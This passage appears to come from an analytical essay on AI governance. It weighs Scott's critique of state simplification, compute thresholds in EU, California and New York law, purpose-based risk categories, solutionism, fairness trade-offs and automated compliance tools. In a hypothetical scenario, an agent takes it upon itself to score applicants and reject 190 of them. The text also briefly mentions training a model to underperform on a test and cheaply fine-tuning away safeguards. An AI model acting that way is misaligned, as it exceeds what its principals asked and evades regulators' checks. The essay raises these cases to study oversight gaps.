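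4. People usually correct such mistakes before they become disasters, unless the planners are too confident to listen, the state is strong enough to force the plan through, and society is too weak to resist.

Conclusion: the worst disasters of state planning occur where simplification, high-modernist belief, coercive power and a weak society come together.

Critics generally accept that states have to simplify, but they disagree about how much good it does. Scott accepts that some tasks, such as vaccination and disaster relief, need a central state. Donald Boudreaux, an economist who replied to Scott's essay, adds that standard names and numbers help strangers trade. An American lender can use a Social Security number to check the record of someone it has never met.

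Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang provided more systematic evidence in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017). They measured how much states know about their populations by the accuracy of ages in censuses. Where records are poor, many people give a round number such as 40 or 45, so the census shows too many people of those ages. Lee and Zhang found that more legible populations tended to pay more tax and receive more public goods. They argue that a state with good information can catch people who benefit from public services without contributing. Rounded ages can also reflect poor schooling, which makes the link harder to interpret. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generally better off when the state knows little about them.

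The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong attacks the second premise in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*. He argues that local arrangements can protect people from a clumsy state but can also leave them at the mercy of a local strongman. In 542 the Roman emperor Justinian complained that landlords were hiring away soldiers whom the state had trained and paid. Anoup, a tenant of Flavius Apion, one of the great landlords of the time, was in debt and his cattle had died. He wrote to Apion begging for mercy and called himself a "wretched slave", though he was legally free. DeLong takes the letter as a sign that Apion could have tenants beaten when they displeased him, and that the emperor was too far away to see or prevent it.

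A single letter cannot show how common this was, and DeLong admits that we don't know what Anoup thought. But it does show that what is local is not necessarily good for local people. More information would not have solved Justinian's problem either, because Apion had also headed Justinian's bureaucracy.

Russell Hardin, a political theorist at New York University, questioned the cause given in the third premise. In a 2001 review, he concluded that Soviet collective farms failed because of bad incentives, not because planners ignored local knowledge. Farmers who know their soil perfectly will still work less if the state takes the extra harvest. China's later reforms fit this explanation. From the late 1970s, households could farm their own plots and keep what they grew above a quota, and output rose quickly. But households also regained control over how to farm, so the reforms fit Scott's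 explanation too. The difference matters for AI oversight. If the problem is missing knowledge, regulators should consult the people who build and use the systems, but if it is incentives, those people may know about a danger and have good reasons to keep quiet.

Schemes that look crude can also do what their designers wanted. Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University and an admirer of Scott's book, observes that the planners it describes often learn much of what they need for administration. France collected its door and window tax for more than a century. Whether the tax failed depends on whether the aim was to raise money or to house people well.

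Critics of the final premise say that the four conditions do not deserve equal blame. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on overgrown brush, drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist, with the authoritarian state as the arsonist, and argues that the book should have been mainly a critique of authoritarianism. This criticism seems right about moral responsibility, but it is less helpful to an official designing a reporting form, who can change the form but not the system of government.

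The conclusion also depends on how Scott chose his cases. David Laitin, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote in a 1999 review that the evidence was selective and that Scott made little attempt to weigh cases that did not fit. Suppose 100 schemes met all four conditions and ten became disasters. Readers of a book about only those ten might think that the conditions made disaster nearly certain, when the actual rate was 10%. This objection is weaker against Scott's claim that the conditions are necessary, because that claim can be tested by studying disasters. But he would have to study all of them, or at least a fair sample.

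These criticisms leave the first two premises largely intact, unless they are taken to mean that local arrangements are benign. The third premise describes something that can happen, and clearly did in the German forests, but the book cannot establish how often it happens.

### High-tech modernism

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) applies Scott's ideas to machine learning. Farrell and Fourcade use "high-tech modernism" to mean the use of algorithms and digital data to sort people and things, which partly replaces the files and forms of older bureaucracies and partly works on top of them. They see the same wish to control behind the old and new methods, but find three differences in how the sorting works.

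Algorithms throw away less information than high-modernist officials did. A nineteenth-century official had a few broad categories, while Netflix sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities". The categories also change as people act, since each film a viewer chooses can move that viewer to another group. People often don't know how an algorithm has classified them, so they may not know there is anything to complain about. Under high modernism the public could see the categories and complain, although officials often ignored the complaints.

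Farrell and Fourcade use American credit as an example. Until the 1970s, lenders openly judged applicants by traits such as sex, race and marital status, and refused loans in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. This was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map and organise against it. After legislators banned this discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Some later systems used signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Racial disparities could persist, but borrowers found it harder to recognise that they had been treated alike and to act together.

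Farrell and Fourcade write about how algorithms classify people, whereas overseers use AI governance frameworks to classify algorithms and the companies that make them. Most of these frameworks use old-fashioned categories. The EU's four risk levels, for example, are broad and public, so companies can read them and argue about where they belong. Scott's account tends to understate this advantage of crude categories.

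New York City's hiring law involves both kinds of classification. The city relied on complaints from applicants who could not see how the tool had sorted them.

### When the governed are powerful companies

Scott's planners faced peasants. AI regulators face some of the richest companies in the world, so it isn't obvious that his theory applies.

Administrative simplification clearly does. Risk levels, impact ratios and management checklists all reduce complicated systems to a few things that an outsider can compare.

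AI governance frameworks only partly reflect high-modernist belief. Some of that belief appears in the hope that one text can serve both a hospital and a bank, and in what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls solutionism, the habit of recasting political problems as technical ones. But the frameworks show far less confidence than Tanzania's planners did. NIST expects to keep revising its framework, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of its substance to later standards.

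AI regulators mostly lack coercive power. New York City has enforced its hiring law poorly, and EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Few AI regulators could now force through a bad plan against determined opposition, though this could change because the EU can eventually impose very large fines.

The large companies are also strong enough to resist. They can lobby, go to court, delay a product or rewrite their own safety policies. Farrell and Fourcade write that platform companies dislike making even small changes to their algorithms at a regulator's request because they fear setting a precedent. Smaller firms have much less power to resist, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has almost none.

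Two of Scott's four necessary conditions are largely absent, so his theory gives little reason to expect AI rules to cause a disaster like Tanzania's. The door and window tax is a better guide to what might go wrong. Overseers choose something easy to count, companies adjust it with little effort, and the records improve while the systems stay much the same. DeLong's landlord is also relevant because he was powerful, hard to monitor and well connected in the government that was supposed to restrain him.

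Resistance is also harder to interpret when it comes from companies. Scott mostly treats it as a sign that planners have missed something, and sometimes this will be true of resistance to AI rules. Engineers may object to a required test because they know from experience that it measures the wrong thing. But a company may make the same objection because the test is expensive or would reveal a fault. A regulator with no engineers of its own and no access to the system would have trouble telling which reason was behind the objection.

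Voluntary frameworks avoid the coercion that Scott worried about, but they let participants choose what to reveal. Timothy B. Lee, a technology policy scholar who also replied to Scott's essay, gives the internet as an example of standardisation that people chose for themselves. Common addresses make it easy to find computers, people and documents, "but only if they want to be found". This works well for publishing a blog but much less well for finding out whether an AI company has ignored a failed safety test.

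## Compute thresholds and risk categories in AI law

General AI laws rely mostly on two simplifications. They classify AI models by how much computation developers used to train them, and AI systems by the purpose for which their makers sell them. Officials can then decide which rules apply without first assessing how dangerous a system is, which can take months of testing and requires access they may not have.

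### Estimating training compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in training is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

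A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, gives nearly the same figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models, 6.3 × 10^24 for the one with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 for the one with 405 billion.

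Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on more than its size. The smaller model would cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of these chips would take more than three weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it.

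### The lines in the EU, California and New York

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or make images or video from text. This is only an indication, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is out of scope even at 10^24 operations. The Commission first proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It raised the number after deciding that it did not want to regulate models like its smaller examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research.

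The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

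California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later training through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

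New York's RAISE Act has the same two tests, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is not yet in force. Its first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and covered some small models trained on a larger model's output, according to JD Supra. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

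| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the most capable models | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million, for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature, with yearly advice from the new oversight office |

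The revenue test exempts small firms, but a company can build a very capable model before it sells much. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could pay that and still not have to write a safety framework in California. The state's legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, according to an analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53*.

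### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know in advance roughly how many operations they will use. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures during training, whereas it can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

Compute is also fairly hard to hide. Most developers need thousands of chips, often in someone else's data centre, and the owner can see how long the chips ran without seeing the model or its training data. With the same methods and data, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules usually gets a weaker model. A developer could much more easily avoid a rule based on a test score, by training the model to do badly on that test.

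The third advantage is that a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. A university laboratory that adapts a small model can tell that it is exempt without commissioning a risk assessment.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its errors in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. That is strong enough for choosing which models to examine first, but too weak for deciding what safeguards each one needs.

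They therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, then deciding what to do based on tests of the model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) largely agrees and warns against using a compute threshold to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The EU and California mostly follow this advice, since crossing their compute thresholds triggers duties to evaluate and report but does not by itself block a model's release.

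### How capable models can stay below the line

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the main evidence is public. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

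Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained its small model on far more text than Falcon's developers used, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta's model performed better with only about a fifth of the compute. This still supports Hooker's point, though the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

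Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. If that amount halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, and would fall below the EU's threshold even if its developer did nothing to evade it.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The EU tries to account for some of the teacher's contribution by counting the operations used to generate the training data. But generating text takes only about 2 operations per parameter per token. A teacher with 400 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens with 8 × 10^23 operations, and training a 70-billion-parameter student on them would take another 4.2 × 10^23. The total is still about a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of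 AI Compute* points out that the EU could still classify such a student as high-impact on the basis of benchmarks. California's law does not provide for classification by benchmarks.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advised regulators not to count the compute used at this stage, partly because it was then typically about 1% of the main run's. That advice is now outdated because developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning, and the EU and California were probably right to count it.

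There is another gap when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original compute, or less than 3.6 × 10^23 operations for this model. The Commission's rule sensibly exempts a firm that teaches a model its house style, but it also exempts someone who uses a small amount of compute to remove the model's safeguards.

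Computation at the time of use is the hardest of these problems for a training threshold. If a model solves a difficult task in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This helps only if the user can recognise the right answer, but a computer can often check answers in software and mathematics. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10^17 operations for all 300 attempts, less than a ten-millionth of its training compute.

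Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's rules, the revoked American executive order on AI and Britain's emerging rules all impose no duties based on the computation a model uses when it runs. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from this extra computation tend to level off, so giving 100,000 times more of it to a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of it. Recent models use the extra computation much better, so this limit is less reassuring than it was.

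### How many models cross the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not confidently say were below that level. Many developers do not publish their compute figures, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates them from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 could therefore easily be on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The developer knows the true figure, but a regulator that depends on outside estimates will often be unsure whether the developer should have notified it.

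Forecasts suggest that many models will soon exceed the higher threshold, 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

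These forecasts matter because officials have to review what developers submit. If an official needs three months to check one model's evaluations, checking 33 models within a year takes about 8 officials, and checking 165 takes about 41.

A regulator therefore has reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. It might lower the threshold because dangerous capabilities require less compute over time, or raise it because the number of models above it is growing and officials will otherwise spend most of their time on models that are no longer remarkable.

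No one has a good method for choosing the threshold either. Hooker notes that none of the policies justified 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international treaties, and the four that named a threshold would ban training above levels from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range. The proposals' different aims explain only part of this range.

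### Proposed replacements

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, for example to cover the top few percent of models released each year. This would keep the workload steady, but the number of models covered would not depend on how many were dangerous. If the law covered the top five of 100 models and 20 were dangerous, it would miss at least 15 of them. If none were dangerous, the developers of the top five would still have to do the paperwork. Developers also could not be sure before training whether they would be covered, since that would depend on what their competitors released.

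Hooker also proposes an index that combines several measures, so that a developer cannot avoid regulation by changing only one. This seems better in principle, though tests become less informative as models improve, and someone has to decide how much weight each measure gets. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users, to catch models that could do harm because so many people use them. That number is unknown before release, so it could only supplement an earlier filter.

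*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if lawmakers tried to fix a compute threshold by also counting the computation used to run a model, whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on how people used it. The same model could be below the threshold when a student asks for a recipe and above it when a company runs it for a week on a chemistry problem.

Ansari instead looks at how overseers could monitor and control models in use, for instance through the companies that host them. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible mechanisms. But this readiness applies only when the host cooperates and users have modest skill, and Ansari rates none of the 20 adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models.

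### Sorting systems by intended purpose

The AI Act's four risk levels apply to AI systems, meaning the products and services that people use, and not to the models inside them. The level depends mostly on the system's intended purpose, the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software that scores exams is high-risk, while software that recommends films faces almost no duties, even if both use the same statistical method.

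Regulating ordinary software by its use is sensible. The harm from a wrong score depends far more on whether the score decides someone's loan than on how the software calculated it. A provider normally knows what its product is for, so it can look up the rules before building it.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as the software in a surgical robot, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and education. A system with a listed use is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

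The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained only this scheme for systems. The European Parliament explains that it and the Council of member states added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by capability. A large language model can write a poem, sort CVs and explain a tax form, so regulators cannot classify it by a single purpose. If they placed every such model in the high-risk category because someone might use it for hiring, a poetry website would bear the compliance costs. Regulating only the finished products would make a small firm that built a hiring tool answer for a model it had not trained and could not inspect. The separate chapter requires the model's developer to give such firms documentation, and puts further duties on developers of the most capable models.

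### A borderline case: an office assistant that hires

Suppose a software firm builds an assistant on another company's large model and sells it for use with email, calendars and documents. A warehouse manager uses the assistant to arrange job interviews.

The scheduling assistant is not banned, although it would be if it judged applicants' emotions from their video interviews. Hiring is on the high-risk list, but the assistant is not classed as high-risk because finding a free hour in two calendars is a narrow procedural task. It may still have to tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI system.

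The manager then asks it to rank 200 applicants. If the firm had advertised this feature, the assistant would clearly be high-risk and the firm would have a provider's duties. But if the firm's documents mention only email and calendars, those duties could pass to the warehouse company, because the Act treats a user who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider. The company would then have to document and test a system whose workings it cannot see. The model's developer would have its own duties however the manager used the assistant.

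Now suppose the assistant is an agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The manager writes only "fill the warehouse job by Friday". The agent reads the applications, looks up the applicants online, scores them and rejects 190. It chose to rank them because that was a convenient step, though neither the firm nor the manager had asked for a ranking.

The category now depends on how broadly a regulator reads "intended purpose". If the intended purpose of a general office agent covers every office task, including hiring, then an agent that mostly orders paper could be high-risk. Under a narrow reading, an agent that rejected 190 job applicants could avoid the high-risk category because no document mentioned hiring. Providers could encourage the narrow reading by adding "not for use in recruitment" to their terms, and they would lose little business if customers ignored it.

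Ansari argues that an agent's abilities lie as much in its tools, memory and surrounding software as in the model itself. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to reject applicants once someone connects it to a company's email. The developer, the firm that adds the tools and the manager who sets the goal may be different parties, and perhaps none of them knows everything the agent will do.

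One possible fix is to attach the duty to an action, for example by requiring any agent to stop for human approval before it scores a job applicant. This would suit agents better than a risk category chosen before sale. But the agent's software would have to detect the action reliably, and officials would need records of the agent's steps to check that it had stopped.

### What a better number could fix

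The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations was a reasonable proxy for this in 2023 but has since become a poor one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which was among the best models in 2023. It puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, so by early 2025 a model could cross the threshold with about 2% of the compute used for the largest model.

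The EU can correct its compute threshold fairly easily, because Article 51 obliges the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. California's legislators chose a slower process. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, and the state's technology department will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Regulators can also correct a poor rule about which compute to count, such as one that leaves out reinforcement learning.

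Other failures would remain wherever the threshold was set. Suppose model A took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and can help someone make a pathogen, while model B took 3 × 10^25 and cannot. A threshold of 10^25 covers only B, and any threshold low enough to cover A also covers B. Distillation and heavy computation at the time of use make cases like A more common, so regulators also need other evidence, such as a test of what the model can do.

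A dangerous specialised model, such as one for biology, could well fall below every compute threshold now in law. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found no public ones. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025, most of them presumably harmless, and a biology model that cannot generate language would still fall outside the Commission's guidelines.

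The list of high-risk uses can fail in the same two ways. It can omit a harmful use, which legislators can fix by adding it, much as they would correct a number. It can also miss an agent whose provider never named a purpose on the list. A longer list does not help then, because the law relies on a description written before anyone knew what the agent would do.

The EU partly allows for failures of the compute proxy by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, including after a warning from its scientific panel. But the Commission must first learn that the model exists and find out what it can do. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below its compute threshold, so a developer that trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to report on it to the state under that law.

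## Technological solutionism and the search for a technical fix

Legislators who find that a compute threshold misses dangerous models can look for a better measure, because they roughly agree on what they want to catch. But people disagree about what a goal such as fairness means, and a new measure may settle that dispute in favour of whoever chose it. Evgeny Morozov based his critique of Silicon Valley on this point in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt published by Policy Options, he defines solutionism as the recasting of complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm can easily optimise.

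### What solutionism is

Morozov names Scott among his predecessors, and solutionism resembles high modernism, the faith in redesigning society from above by scientific plan. But solutionism doesn't require a state or a grand plan, so even a start-up with one app can be solutionist.

Solutionism also differs from optimism about technology. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, treats oversimplified problems and uncritical faith in technology as separate concerns. A regulator who thinks today's bias tests are poor can still be a solutionist if she assumes a good enough test would settle what counts as bias.

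Ordinary engineers also simplify, but they can start from an agreed requirement because the people who commission a bridge and the people who cross it all want it to stay up. If the town is divided over whether to have a bridge at all, structural calculations won't settle the disagreement.

Morozov's argument has four steps:

1. People disagree about what the problem is, and not only about how to solve it.
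2. A technical fix needs one definite description of the problem.
3. Its designers and buyers then measure success by that description.
4. The fix can therefore look successful while the problem that other people cared about remains or gets worse.

Morozov's main example is online university courses. They may be a good way to deliver facts to hundreds of thousands of students, but if education means learning to think critically, the number of graduates per dollar is a poor measure of it. Adam Falk, the president of Williams College, reported that face-to-face contact with professors predicted the intellectual success of Williams students better than their grades or choice of subject. Morozov worries that administrators short of money will choose online courses anyway because they are cheaper, and that the courses' apparent success will weaken support for slower and more expensive reforms.

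Every reform needs some description of the problem, so steps 2 and 3 are not unique to technology. A university that hires more professors has also decided what education is. Morozov himself denies that he is arguing for inaction. I think the argument still has force when the fix makes the description hard to change later, or when nobody collects any evidence except the fix's own measure of success.

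Morozov also claims that some supposed problems, such as inefficiency and ambiguity, are often virtues. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because vague wording can let a court adapt a law to a new kind of AI system but can also let a company avoid the law.

### The abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, turned this kind of criticism into a more specific account of how software designers go wrong. Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. This makes code reusable, but fairness depends on the surroundings. The paper describes five "traps", mostly using software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial:

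- **Framing.** Designers model only part of the system. Suppose the software recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every such recommendation for one group but only half for the other, and detain nobody else, they detain 30% and 15%.
- **Portability.** Designers assume that a tool built for one setting will work in another.
- **Formalism.** Designers replace a social concept with a formula. American regulators compare groups' selection rates, and a ratio below 80% can count against an employer. But the employer may then show that its test is relevant to the job, and the applicant may point to a less discriminatory alternative. New York City's bias audit requires the ratio without these further questions.
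- **Ripple effect.** The tool changes how people behave. Punishment has at least seven traditional purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and judges who see a score for dangerousness may start to give the others less weight.
- **Solutionism.** Designers start from the technology, so they never ask whether to build it.

Portability matters most for universal frameworks. A programmer can treat predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee as the same task of sorting people into two classes, and use the same code for all three. But a method for making the sorting fair relies on assumptions about the world. One designer might accept differences between groups in the data, assuming that the data accurately record the facts that matter, while another might treat those differences as errors to correct, assuming that the groups are basically alike.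 Either assumption might hold in one court but not in another.

Selbst and colleagues compare this with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. The equipment failed because it depended on arrangements that existed in France but not in the villages.

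A governance framework differs from code because people can interpret it. Under NIST's framework, each organisation identifies its own risks, which should make the framework easier to transfer from a bank to a hospital. A framework that prescribes one particular test is more likely to fail in a new setting. But if a framework leaves every choice to the user, an outsider has little to check, so writers of universal rules cannot avoid the portability trap simply by being less specific.

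### Three measures of fairness that cannot all be equal

COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a clear example of the formalism trap. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that no adjustment to the software could have satisfied both sides.

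The proof relies on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the software rates low-risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

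The equation follows from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk (so that 80% reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
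| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The equation gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B.

Equalising the false positive rates would mean giving up one of the other two measures. If the software also wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in group B, it would flag 160 of them alongside 160 reoffenders. A high-risk rating would then be right only 50% of the time in group B, compared with 80% in group A. Alternatively, the software could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep PPV at 80%. It would then flag only 25 non-reoffenders and 100 reoffenders in group A, and miss the other 400 reoffenders.

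No audit protocol can equalize positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate across groups whose base rates differ, unless the software never wrongly flags anyone. In Chouldechova's Florida data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

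The choice among fairness measures is political because different errors harm different people. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about false positives, which can keep him in jail. A possible victim has more reason to care about false negatives. A judge may want a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. In hiring, a false positive might lead to one unnecessary interview for the employer, while a false negative can end an applicant's chances.

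Mathematics is still useful because it shows what users give up with each measure of fairness. The conflict between measures also shrinks as base rates get closer. But the recorded base rates may be wrong. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and readers cannot use the equation to check whether the records are reliable. A universal framework that requires "fairness" must therefore either leave the choice of measure to its users or set one measure for courts, banks and employers alike.

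### Automated compliance checks

Several recent proposals would use software to check whether AI systems follow the rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that such software will become the only feasible way to comply, because manual methods cannot keep up with modern AI. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to bring the cost of complying close to zero. Cheaper compliance would be a benefit, especially to small firms that cannot afford specialist lawyers.

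Existing compliance tools mostly help with the easier task of classifying AI systems. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 public tools, most of them online questionnaires. Ten covered the Act's bans and its rules for deciding what is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight. A few questions can help classify a system, but they cannot establish whether a company's records are adequate.

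None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One asked whether a system used "real-time biometric identification" and classed it as banned if the user said yes. The Act's ban is narrower and concerns police use in public places, so a company with a lawful private system had to give a false answer to continue. Another tool, a chatbot, classed the same system as banned when the chatbot ran on one language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one.

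Better models will probably fix many of these mistakes, but a checker can't use them alone to verify that a company has described its system truthfully. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests language models as assessors by giving them information about fictional high-risk systems. The test can measure how well a model judges a description, but not whether it would notice a false one, because there is no real system to compare the description with. To check a company's description, a checker needs access to the system, its logs or the people who use it.

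Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* makes a more careful proposal, an "automatability trigger". A law would take effect only after the government found that a tool could check compliance cheaply and accurately. Its example is a law restricting exports of neural networks with certain risky capabilities. To trigger the law, a tool must miss no more than 1% of the networks the law covers, wrongly flag no more than 1% of other networks, cost at most $10,000 per check and produce a summary for human review.

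Even with a 1% error rate, the tool could be wrong about most of the networks it flags, by the same arithmetic as in the COMPAS case. If the law covers 10 of 10,000 networks, the tool could flag about 100 harmless ones along with those 10. Only about one flag in eleven would be right, so human review would matter a great deal. Someone must also decide which capabilities are risky before anyone can measure the error rate. If experts disagree about that, the measured rate will depend on whose definition is used.

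Lawfare also suggests that regulators could treat proper use of such a tool as evidence of compliance that other evidence could rebut. This would be reasonable if regulators sometimes inspected the systems directly. Otherwise companies would have a reason to learn which descriptions of their systems pass. Lawfare acknowledges that a government opposed to regulation could delay the trigger, and that some risks may arise before the tools exist.

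### Single safety scores

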